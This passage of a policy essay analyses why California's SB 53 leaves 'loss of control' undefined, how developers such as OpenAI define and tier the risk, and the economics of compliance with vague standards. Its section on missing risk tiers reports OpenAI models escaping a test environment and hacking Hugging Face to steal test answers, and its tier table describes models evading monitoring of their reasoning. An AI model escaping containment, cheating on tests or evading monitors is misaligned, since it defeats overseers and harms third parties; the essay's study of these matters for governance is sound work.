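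The criminologist John Braithwaite challenged the usual view in *Rules and Principles* (2002), arguing that principles can give more certainty than rules when conduct is complex, changes often and involves a lot of money. He used "principle" to mean a broad requirement, close to what Kaplow calls a standard. He accepted that rules give more certainty about simple and stable conduct. But as detailed rules accumulate, they leave gaps and conflict with one another, and well-paid advisers can use the gaps and conflicts to defend almost anything. Closing a gap adds more text for the advisers to work on. Braithwaite later applied the theory to tax in an article that Black (2008) cites as part of a long debate over whether tax law should rely more on principles.

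His argument makes most sense if certainty means more than clear wording. *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation* defines it as the ability to predict how agencies will apply and enforce a regulation. A vague phrase can be quite certain in that sense if officials and firms share an understanding of it. Braithwaite thought they could develop that understanding through regular discussion.

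There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could hold such discussions with all of them. But the resulting understanding may suit the companies better than the public, and outsiders may not know what it is. "Loss of control" has also been a term of California law for less than a year, which is little time to develop a shared meaning. Braithwaite's theory is a reason to think the phrase could become predictable, but not that it already is.

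### Principles now and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest application of these ideas to AI. It treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and argues that lawmakers should choose a point on it separately for each requirement. Most of the team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford.

They propose four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be: how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how closely companies' incentives match the public interest. Four more help decide whether legislators, regulators or the bodies that write technical standards should supply the detail. These concern each body's expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that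 is, each body's incentives, and whether the bodies above it can supervise its work.

Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They stress that the method is coarse and that they are unsure of many of the exact positions.

| Practice | How specific the law should be for now | Who could supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Rather abstract | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
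| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Rather abstract | Mainly developers, who know best how to draw out what their own models can do |
| Reporting and sharing information | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of model weights | Intermediate | Regulators and technical-standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Easier to specify for ordinary software flaws than for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators and technical-standards bodies, with more left to companies on AI flaws |
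| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Technical-standards bodies, which can adapt existing work |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Government for the main topics; companies, academics and civil society for the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Technical-standards bodies for objectives but not for methods |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Developers for the time being, under high-level principles |

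The entry on reporting is the most relevant to "loss of control", because Schuett and colleagues include safety and security incidents among the information that a law might require. They want reporting duties to be specific because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies may have strong reasons to withhold it. California's SB 53, by contrast, sets a deadline for incident reports but does not define "loss of control", one of the main terms that determine whether a developer must report.

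Their framework does not fully settle the matter. They have in mind fairly well-established categories of information, such as the summaries that developers already publish about each model. Nobody has comparable experience with losses of control, and under their framework that limited understanding still favours open wording. But companies' incentives to stay silent favour a definition, and those incentives seem to matter more for a duty whose whole purpose is to inform the government.

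For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers interpreted these principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. As good practices emerged and that expertise grew, the law would probably move gradually towards rules.

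American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles, beginning in the 1990s. The detailed rules had been burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the American military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

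### Whether anyone can do the overseeing

This plan needs a regulator that can recognise a bad interpretation, yet Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. They reply that judging a company's safety practices is much easier than designing them, and that regulators can hire outside experts where they lack knowledge.

That is plausible for written documents. A competent official who could not design a test for dangerous capabilities may still notice that a developer's test leaves out an obvious danger. It is less plausible for incidents, because an official cannot judge one that the developer has not disclosed. More access might solve that problem, but more expertise would not. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest information-sharing duties, investigative powers, and even regulators who work permanently in developers'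 offices.

SB 53 provides much less oversight than this, with no resident inspectors and no outside audits. California has adopted the open wording that Schuett and colleagues recommend for most duties, but not much of the supervision they pair with it. It has also done little to prepare for the later move towards rules, since the yearly review of SB 53's definitions leaves out "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control".

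The plan also assumes that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues were thinking of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But SB 53's reporting duty also covers frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, which would be less able to afford a long dispute with the state over the meaning of two or three words. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

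### Words that opponents can vote for

Legislators bear only part of the total burden on society, which the explanation so far has assumed they want to minimise. They spend time and political capital on writing a definition, while companies, officials and courts deal with the consequences of its absence. Even if a definition imposed a burden of 10 units on legislators and spared everyone else 500, a legislator who considered only the burden of legislating would leave it out.

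Disagreement makes a definition even harder to write. Diver counts reaching agreement as part of the work of writing a rule, and he expects it to take more work when more people are involved and their values are further apart. Groups such as legislatures should therefore favour broad formulas like "unreasonable risk", especially if a smaller group will fill in the details later. One legislator may think "loss of control" covers any injury from a malfunctioning robot, while another may think it covers only a model that escapes onto the internet. Both can vote for the undefined phrase, but at least one would have to give way if the law defined it.

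This political explanation overlaps with the economic one, since a compromise that gets a useful law passed may be worth its later costs. The two differ on whether more knowledge would lead to a better definition. Legislators who lacked knowledge should be able to write one once they learn more, but if they disagreed about what the law should cover, learning more might only make the disagreement plainer.

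The drafting history would be the most direct evidence. If nobody ever proposed a definition of "loss of control", ignorance or lack of interest is the likelier explanation. If legislators removed a definition to win votes, that would suggest compromise. The effort of drafting a definition is probably not the whole explanation, because the EU's Code came out early enough for California's legislators to copy its definition with almost no effort. Copying it would not have helped much, though, because that definition doesn't explain what "reliably" means.

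Researchers could also compare terms across many statutes. Kaplow's model predicts open wording where a term will rarely be applied or the facts change quickly. The compromise explanation predicts it where organised interests disagree, even if the term will be applied every day. "Substantially modified" in SB 53 would be an interesting case, because large developers must apply it whenever they update a model, yet the act leaves each to explain its own approach.

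*The Self-Delegation False Alarm* examined the text of American regulations to test whether judicial deference made agencies write more vaguely. Courts used to defer strongly to agencies' readings of their own regulations, and critics suspected that agencies wrote vaguely on purpose so that they could choose the meaning later. The study found no measurable increase in vagueness in response to that deference. It suggests that officials with limited time and strong professional norms tend to settle for a text that is good enough. This is a reason not to assume that vague wording in statutes must be deliberate, although legislators face different pressures from agency staff. Courts demand detailed reasons from agencies for their regulations, for example, but do not usually ask legislators to justify their choice of words.

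The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* offers another way to test why legislators use vague terms. It ended federal courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. John Meisel, a professor, argued on a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog that the decision gives Congress a reason to draft more precisely, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright’s Penalty-Default Rule* finds the prediction largely persuasive but unproven. Now that judges have the final word, federal statutes should become more precise if members of Congress used vague terms mainly to draw on agencies' expertise, but should change less if members used them because they could not agree. Researchers could use state statutes as a comparison, because *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state law.

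California's next frontier-AI legislation may soon indicate why SB 53 leaves "loss of control" undefined. Governor Newsom's proposals of November 2026 would require the legislature to take up frontier AI again. By then, the state may have received reports showing what developers consider a loss of control. If legislators add a definition based on those reports, they probably left it out of SB 53 for lack of knowledge. Disagreement becomes the more likely explanation if they rewrite the duties that use the phrase but still don't define it.

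## How developers write their own definitions of loss of control

California's SB 53 does not define "loss of control," so a large developer must decide what the term means before it can assess the risk. It does this in its frontier AI framework, where it describes the risk, divides it into tiers, chooses tests to show which tier a model has reached, and decides who will judge the results. The act requires the developer to follow the framework once it is published, so the developer's own description of the risk becomes part of its legal duty.

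Companies wrote such documents before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since adopted the idea, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR has also written a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which distinguishes passages derived from the Code, from SB 53 and from neither. Its definition of loss of control comes from the Code. The Code does not prescribe risk tiers, so METR says developers can write their own. The template's sample tier for cyberattacks is nonetheless quite precise. A model reaches it by solving, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

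### A dispute over two columns

The first public dispute about such a document under SB 53 began about five weeks after the act took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by omitting safeguards that this rating required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the accusation and was confident it had complied.

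The disagreement concerns a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), then the company's main safety policy. For each capability level, one column describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards. At the High level for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) whenever OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale. The risk column describes a model that gets around the company's restrictions and monitoring, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

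The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had both capabilities. In the system card, OpenAI called its existing wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and added that he had seen no credible argument for OpenAI's position. But one credible argument is that the heading of the safeguards column calls them "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the neighbouring column. Protection against misalignment would address only one of those risks, the one that depends on autonomy. Fuller, who thought that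 people understand a rule through its purpose, might have read the table the same way.

But the safeguards column already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added a second. Another table in the policy gives OpenAI's reading limited support. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any tracked area. This requirement would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating there already triggered the safeguards on its own. But it would still matter for models with a High rating in biology, so the critics' reading does not make it pointless.

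Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI had to decide that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and its case for this was weaker. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an older, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

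The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model on difficult cybersecurity tasks and observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. This is a reason for caution, although it does not show that the model could run a cyberattack without direction.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but it applied that rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have treated autonomy the same way. That would have settled the matter against OpenAI under either reading of the table.

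The interpretation mattered in practice because OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it conceded in the system card would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It could have avoided the dispute by amending the policy before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it released the model with a note explaining what the existing policy had meant.

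### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written specifically for the new laws. It serves as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained in force as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

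OpenAI's new framework has a category for loss of control, which the older one lacks. California's SB 53 leaves the term undefined. OpenAI defines it as risks from the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is almost exactly the wording of the European Code. The category also includes two items from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

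The two parts do not always cover the same cases. Suppose a criminal tells a model to steal from online bank accounts and leaves it running overnight. The model complies and would stop if asked, so nobody has lost the ability to direct it or shut it down, but its conduct would be theft if a human did it. The Code's wording seems to exclude this case, while SB 53's seems to include it.

Six pages later, OpenAI defines the term slightly differently. The first passage treats a model evading its developer's controls as a kind of loss of control, but the second treats it as something that loss of control "could result in". A model that evades its monitors for an hour, but that its operators can shut down at any moment, fits the first passage better than the second. Neither passage defines "reliably", and neither does the Code.

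The framework divides the risk into three tiers, each of which combines a level of skill with a level of deception.

| Tier | Skill and autonomy | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts | Shows basic awareness of its situation when prompted; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
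| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect that it is evading human control, or rule this out |

OpenAI doesn't explain how to classify a model whose skill and capacity for deception fall in different tiers. A model might outperform every human expert without showing any ability to hide what it is doing. That model would be in Tier 1 if a tier requires both, but in Tier 3 if either is enough. None of the tiers contains a number like those in METR's sample tier for cyberattacks, although the Code calls for measurable tiers. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

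Tier 3 is also difficult to test for. A model reaches it when monitoring no longer gives reliable evidence about the model, so a clean monitoring record could come from either a harmless model or one in the highest tier. Better drafting alone would not solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists metrics for loss of control among the tools policymakers need but nobody has yet developed.

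OpenAI runs tests before deployment that approximate whether a model has reached a new tier. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on other evidence, such as the views of outside experts and the quality of the tests. An outsider who knows every test score therefore cannot work out which tier the model should be in. A company with imperfect tests has good reason to use judgment, and OpenAI notes that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

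### The halt that stayed voluntary

The cybersecurity tiers show what OpenAI moved into its legally required framework and what it left out. The Preparedness Framework's highest cybersecurity level is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

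In the newer framework, Tier 3 for cybersecurity has nearly the same wording but no promise to halt. The framework instead contains a general commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, unless further safeguards reduce them enough. It does not assign specific safeguards to each tier.

SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its frontier AI framework, and since May the company has used that name for a newer document than its Preparedness Framework. In February Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but by July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...* (Nolan, 2026), the same reporter described that policy as voluntary. The state could still argue that OpenAI must follow both, because OpenAI says in the newer document that the two together set out its practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of governance.

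OpenAI's newer, legally required framework is stricter than its Preparedness Framework in one respect, because SB 53 made the company address smaller disasters. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer framework uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

OpenAI can revise the newer framework fairly easily. Its legal department oversees revisions, and a board committee reviews material changes. The company must publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change after it has taken effect.

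### The missing risk tiers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had both broken out of an internal test environment. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards from the February dispute were.

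Several safety experts also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, which should have halted their development. Johnston agreed but acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, because it might require the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical but promised a technical report after its review.

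By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. That rating did not necessarily forbid the release, because the policy requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The Midas Project's next complaint concerned the newer framework and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and then Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them under loss of control or the framework's other categories.

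OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It pointed to the evaluations it had published under the Preparedness Framework and described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices meet legal requirements. That answer is reasonable for cybersecurity and biological weapons, which both documents cover, but poor for loss of control. Although the Preparedness Framework has a category for self-improvement and lists related abilities, such as resisting shutdown, as subjects for research, it sets no loss-of-control tiers.

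OpenAI's best defence is that it never explicitly promised to publish a tier for each model. It committed to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and a company that calls its tiers exploratory can argue that using them was not yet practicable. However, OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and it promised to document the results of its assessments in the reports that SB 53 requires it to publish. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" would not excuse a missing assessment, though it might excuse a missing tier.

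OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic computer environments. It also discusses how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. Readers can see how Astra compares with its predecessor, but without a tier they cannot tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra can evade human control.

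In February, the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but the caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

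### Thresholds at other companies

Other developers' commitments have also caused trouble. The table compares OpenAI's newer framework with documents from Anthropic, Google and xAI. The entries for those three companies come from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in which Gallagher argues for a position and draws on the Midas Project's own tracking.

| Document | Threshold | Consequence | How the company applied it |
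|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Three exploratory tiers for loss of control | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Published no tiers for its main releases from June to September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before version 3.0 | Specified levels of capability | Matching safeguards, or a pause | Dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026 |
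| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Risk tiers | No binding safeguards | Uses this document, not the policy above, to comply with SB 53 |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | An update with "meaningful new capabilities" or materially better performance | New evaluations | At first relied on an earlier model's evaluations for a much stronger update |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework | Lying more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK | No deployment | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% |

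The xAI case is the most surprising because the company had set a numerical threshold. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the limit and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk for models that act on their own, as coding models do. Because the threshold was precise, the dispute was about which models it covered rather than how much lying was too much. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, three months before the act could have penalised it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a lying rate of 49%, just within the limit.

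Google's threshold depended on the word "material". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which is plausible but unproven.

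Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary commitments before OpenAI did. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a compliance framework that Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy remained voluntary, so two months later Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without weakening the framework the law required.

### Edelman on how organisations shape the law

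The sociologist Lauren Edelman's account of how organisations respond to ambiguous laws fits part of this history. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but did not define discrimination. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these from one organisation to another. An employer could adopt them all without changing whom it hired or promoted.

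Judges then began to treat the offices and procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over time, and were most likely to do so when ruling on features of an organisation that they could not observe directly.

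A judge cannot directly observe whether a model is likely to evade human control, but can much more easily see that a company has three tiers, an advisory group and an annual review. Under the Code's definition of best practice, what companies routinely do can also become part of the legal standard before any case reaches court.

The theory also fits SB 53 less well because SB 53 doesn't prohibit losing control of a model. The law did prohibit discrimination, and employers' policies were supposed to be a means of preventing it. Under SB 53, following a written framework is itself one of the main duties. Judges don't need to mistake paperwork for compliance, because the legislature has already made paperwork much of what compliance requires.

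The paperwork has also protected companies less than Edelman's account would suggest. The Midas Project based both of its accusations on OpenAI's published words. Companies therefore have a reason to write frameworks that give critics less to quote. This could explain phrases like "where appropriate and practicable", although lawyers also use such phrases out of habit.

### Expert knowledge and weak promises

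The argument for letting developers write the definitions is that they know the technology better than policymakers do. Schuett and colleagues would leave much of the detail on capability thresholds to developers, with regulators overseeing them. Gallagher cites a similar argument from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to choose good ones. OpenAI's tiers give this argument some support, since few legislators would have thought to ask whether a model can evade monitoring of its written reasoning or insert software flaws that survive expert review.

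Developers also know about events that nobody else has seen. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

Yet OpenAI used little of this knowledge in its definition, which it assembled from the Code and the statute. A company that knows a great deal about a risk may still promise very little. If one developer promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises three and runs all three, the first has tested its model more thoroughly but is the only one to have broken its framework. Mowshowitz made this criticism of SB 53 in February, arguing that it punished OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not having met them.

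The fines may be too small to affect developers' behavior much. Mowshowitz doubted that avoiding a penalty of a few million dollars would justify delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day. If he is right, fines that small should not deter a company from making strong promises either. The accusation of breaking the law may matter more than the fine, because it is far easier to explain to the public than a disagreement about two columns in a table.

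Comparing each company's legal framework with its voluntary policy gives a rough test of these incentives. If companies mainly used their freedom to put their best knowledge into the legal framework, it should be at least as demanding as the voluntary policy. OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in its voluntary policy, although its legal framework covers smaller disasters and adds loss of control as a category. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's stronger commitments were all in its voluntary policy. Two companies are a small sample, but both included knowledge about risks in their legal frameworks more readily than promises about what they would do.

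The law cannot be the only cause, because voluntary commitments weakened too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. But the company dropped its commitment to pause, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it could not make such commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". A legal duty that applied equally to every developer would reduce that pressure. SB 53 instead binds each developer to its own document, so the developer that makes the strongest commitments still has the most to lose. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a federal law, calls for more than individual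 company policies.

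## Whether uncertain duties make firms do less or more

A developer that has written its own definition of loss of control cannot be sure that the state will accept it, but must still decide how much to spend on investigating malfunctions, training staff and reporting doubtful cases. According to the minimal compliance claim, a firm in this position does the least it can defend. Economists have known since the 1980s that uncertainty can have this effect, or can make a firm do more than the law probably requires.

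### Aiming at a line nobody can see

In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) asked how a profit-maximising firm behaves when it knows a legal standard only roughly. The simplest version of their model uses a fixed fine, a case they had already analysed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

The firm spends an amount x on care. A court later decides how much care was enough, and the firm pays a penalty L if it spent less than that. The firm doesn't know the court's figure in advance, but it believes that the figure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the figure lies within s of m. The chance that x is enough is Φ((x − m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the firm chooses x to minimise

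x + L × (1 − Φ((x − m)/s)).

One more unit of care costs 1. It also lowers the chance of a penalty by the height of the bell curve at x, which is φ((x − m)/s)/s, where φ is the standard bell curve. That saves the firm L times as much. The firm should keep spending until the saving falls to 1, which happens at

x = m + s × √(2 ln(L/(s√(2π)))).

The firm must then compare the total cost at this point with the cost of taking no care, which is sometimes lower. Suppose the standard is most likely to be 10 and the penalty is 20.

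| Spread of the standard (s) | Firm's spending on care | Chance of a penalty | Spending plus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfectly clear standard) | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 2% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 17% | 18.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 89% | 17.9 |

Under the perfectly clear standard, the firm does exactly what the law requires. With a little uncertainty, a firm that spent 10 would have an even chance of paying 20, and spending 12 instead nearly removes that risk. With a spread of 5, the firm needs a bigger margin and spends almost 50% more than the standard probably requires.

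At a spread of 8, the bell curve is so flat that spending on care always costs more than it saves. Even at the curve's highest point, one more unit of spending cuts the chance of a penalty by slightly less than five percentage points, which saves slightly less than 1. A firm that spends 10 expects to lose 20 in total, compared with 17.9 for a firm that spends nothing.

The firm's best choice drops abruptly from about 14.5 to zero as the spread passes about 6. So if two similar developers differ slightly in how unpredictable they think the courts are, one could report almost everything and the other almost nothing.

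A bell curve with a spread of 8 artificially gives the firm an 11% chance that the court will demand no care at all. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects to such curves because even a very vague law usually has some conduct that everyone agrees is illegal. The objection is fair, but the firm in this example still does better by taking no care. If we cut off the curve at zero and rescale the rest, so that a firm that does nothing always pays, taking no care costs 20, while the best positive level of care costs about 20.9 in total.

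### How the size and shape of the penalty matter

Lowering the penalty makes firms stop trying to comply at a lower level of uncertainty. With a penalty of 15 instead of 20, the firm still spends about 11.9 when the spread is 1, but it spends nothing when the spread is 5. A lower chance of enforcement has the same effect. If the state punishes only three-quarters of violations, a firm that doesn't mind risk treats a penalty of 20 like a certain penalty of 15. If the state punishes only half, the firm treats it like a penalty of 10 and has no financial reason to comply, even with a perfectly clear standard.

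In this model, a firm that takes any care spends at least the expected standard, m, so when the expected penalty is below m, the firm spends nothing, however clear or vague the law is. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If adequate monitoring for loss of control cost $5 million and a single fine were the only consequence of neglecting it, the developer would save money by neglecting it, even if the law defined loss of control better. But filing a report on an accident that the developer has already investigated should cost far less than $1 million in staff time, so uncertainty about the law could still affect what the developer does in that case.

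Economists often recommend multiplying a penalty to make up for violations that escape punishment. If the state catches one violation in ten, the penalty would be ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell showed that this multiplier can be too large when legal uncertainty already makes firms overcomply. Raskolnikov would multiply penalties only to offset the chance of going undetected, not doubt about what the law means. Either approach might call for a penalty above a statutory cap.

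How uncertainty affects a firm's precautions depends on how the penalty grows with the violation, as well as on its maximum. Calfee and Craswell identified two opposing effects. A careless firm may escape punishment, which weakens its reason to take care, but each additional precaution also makes escape more likely, which strengthens that reason. The second effect depends on the penalty jumping sharply between just complying and just failing. If the penalty starts near zero for a slight violation and rises only in line with the extra harm, the firm gains little from a safety margin, and uncertainty only leads it to undercomply.

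SB 53's penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a court might understandably impose a smaller penalty on a developer that read "loss of control" slightly too narrowly. But if developers expected that leniency, they would have less reason to read the term broadly.

### Spending more and complying less

A firm that takes more care isn't necessarily more likely to comply with the law. In the example, raising the spread from 1 to 5 increases spending by almost three units but raises the chance of a penalty from 2% to 17%.

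Raskolnikov, a professor of tax law, found the same pattern when he reran the simulations from the 1980s. In one of them, people choose how much of a harmful activity to carry out, and the legal limit is most likely to be 500. When the spread of possible limits is 100, they choose 407 and have an 82% chance of being within the law. With a spread of 400 they choose 500 and have a 50% chance, and with a spread of 1,000 they choose 626 and have a 45% chance. In 31 of the 40 scenarios he examined, the chance of compliance rose steadily as the law became clearer. In the other nine, the pattern failed only when the law was so uncertain that even flagrant violations had a fair chance of being legal.

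Raskolnikov concluded that regulators who keep the law vague to frighten firms are making a mistake, because they see firms taking more care and assume that compliance has improved. This argument is more persuasive for tax, where nobody knows what share of its assets a company should ideally transfer in a merger, than for AI safety. If a developer spends 14.8 on preventing accidents when the law probably requires 10, the public may be safer even though the developer is more likely to lose in court. Raskolnikov does not claim that a higher chance of compliance is always better for society.

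Firms do not generally act as though vague rules benefit them. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones. Greater uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to reject what a firm has done, while the firm gains nothing from exceeding the standard by a wide margin. The firm in the example would pay up to 8.2 units to have the standard fixed at 10 rather than face a spread of 5. In a survey of 2,580 businesses that Raskolnikov cites, about three-quarters said they would support paying more tax in return for clearer guidance, although their answers did not commit them to paying it.

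Vagueness can also be useful when firms differ. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) notes that under a clear standard, firms with very different costs all take the same level of care. When firms are unsure where the standard lies, those that can take care cheaply tend to take more of it. They may also believe that the law expects more of them, since people judge what is reasonable partly from their own circumstances. A developer with excellent monitoring tools might assume that any reasonable company would notice a model evading its controls. It could also be tempted to assume that a reasonable company might miss this, if that belief saved money. A model that assumes rational beliefs leaves out this possibility.

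### How lawyers wear a standard down

The model takes a firm's beliefs about the law as given, but firms get many of those beliefs from lawyers. Raskolnikov describes how legal advice can become more lenient over time. Suppose a company must transfer "substantially all" of its assets to qualify for a tax benefit. Lawyers first advise that 80% is probably enough. Some deals go ahead, the tax authority does not object, and lawyers begin to treat 80% as safe and to approve slightly lower percentages. Clients also press for lower percentages because they cost less. After several rounds, the accepted reading is much weaker than the original, although no court or official has changed the law. Raskolnikov calls this account somewhat speculative because it rests on his own time in practice and on conversations with other lawyers.

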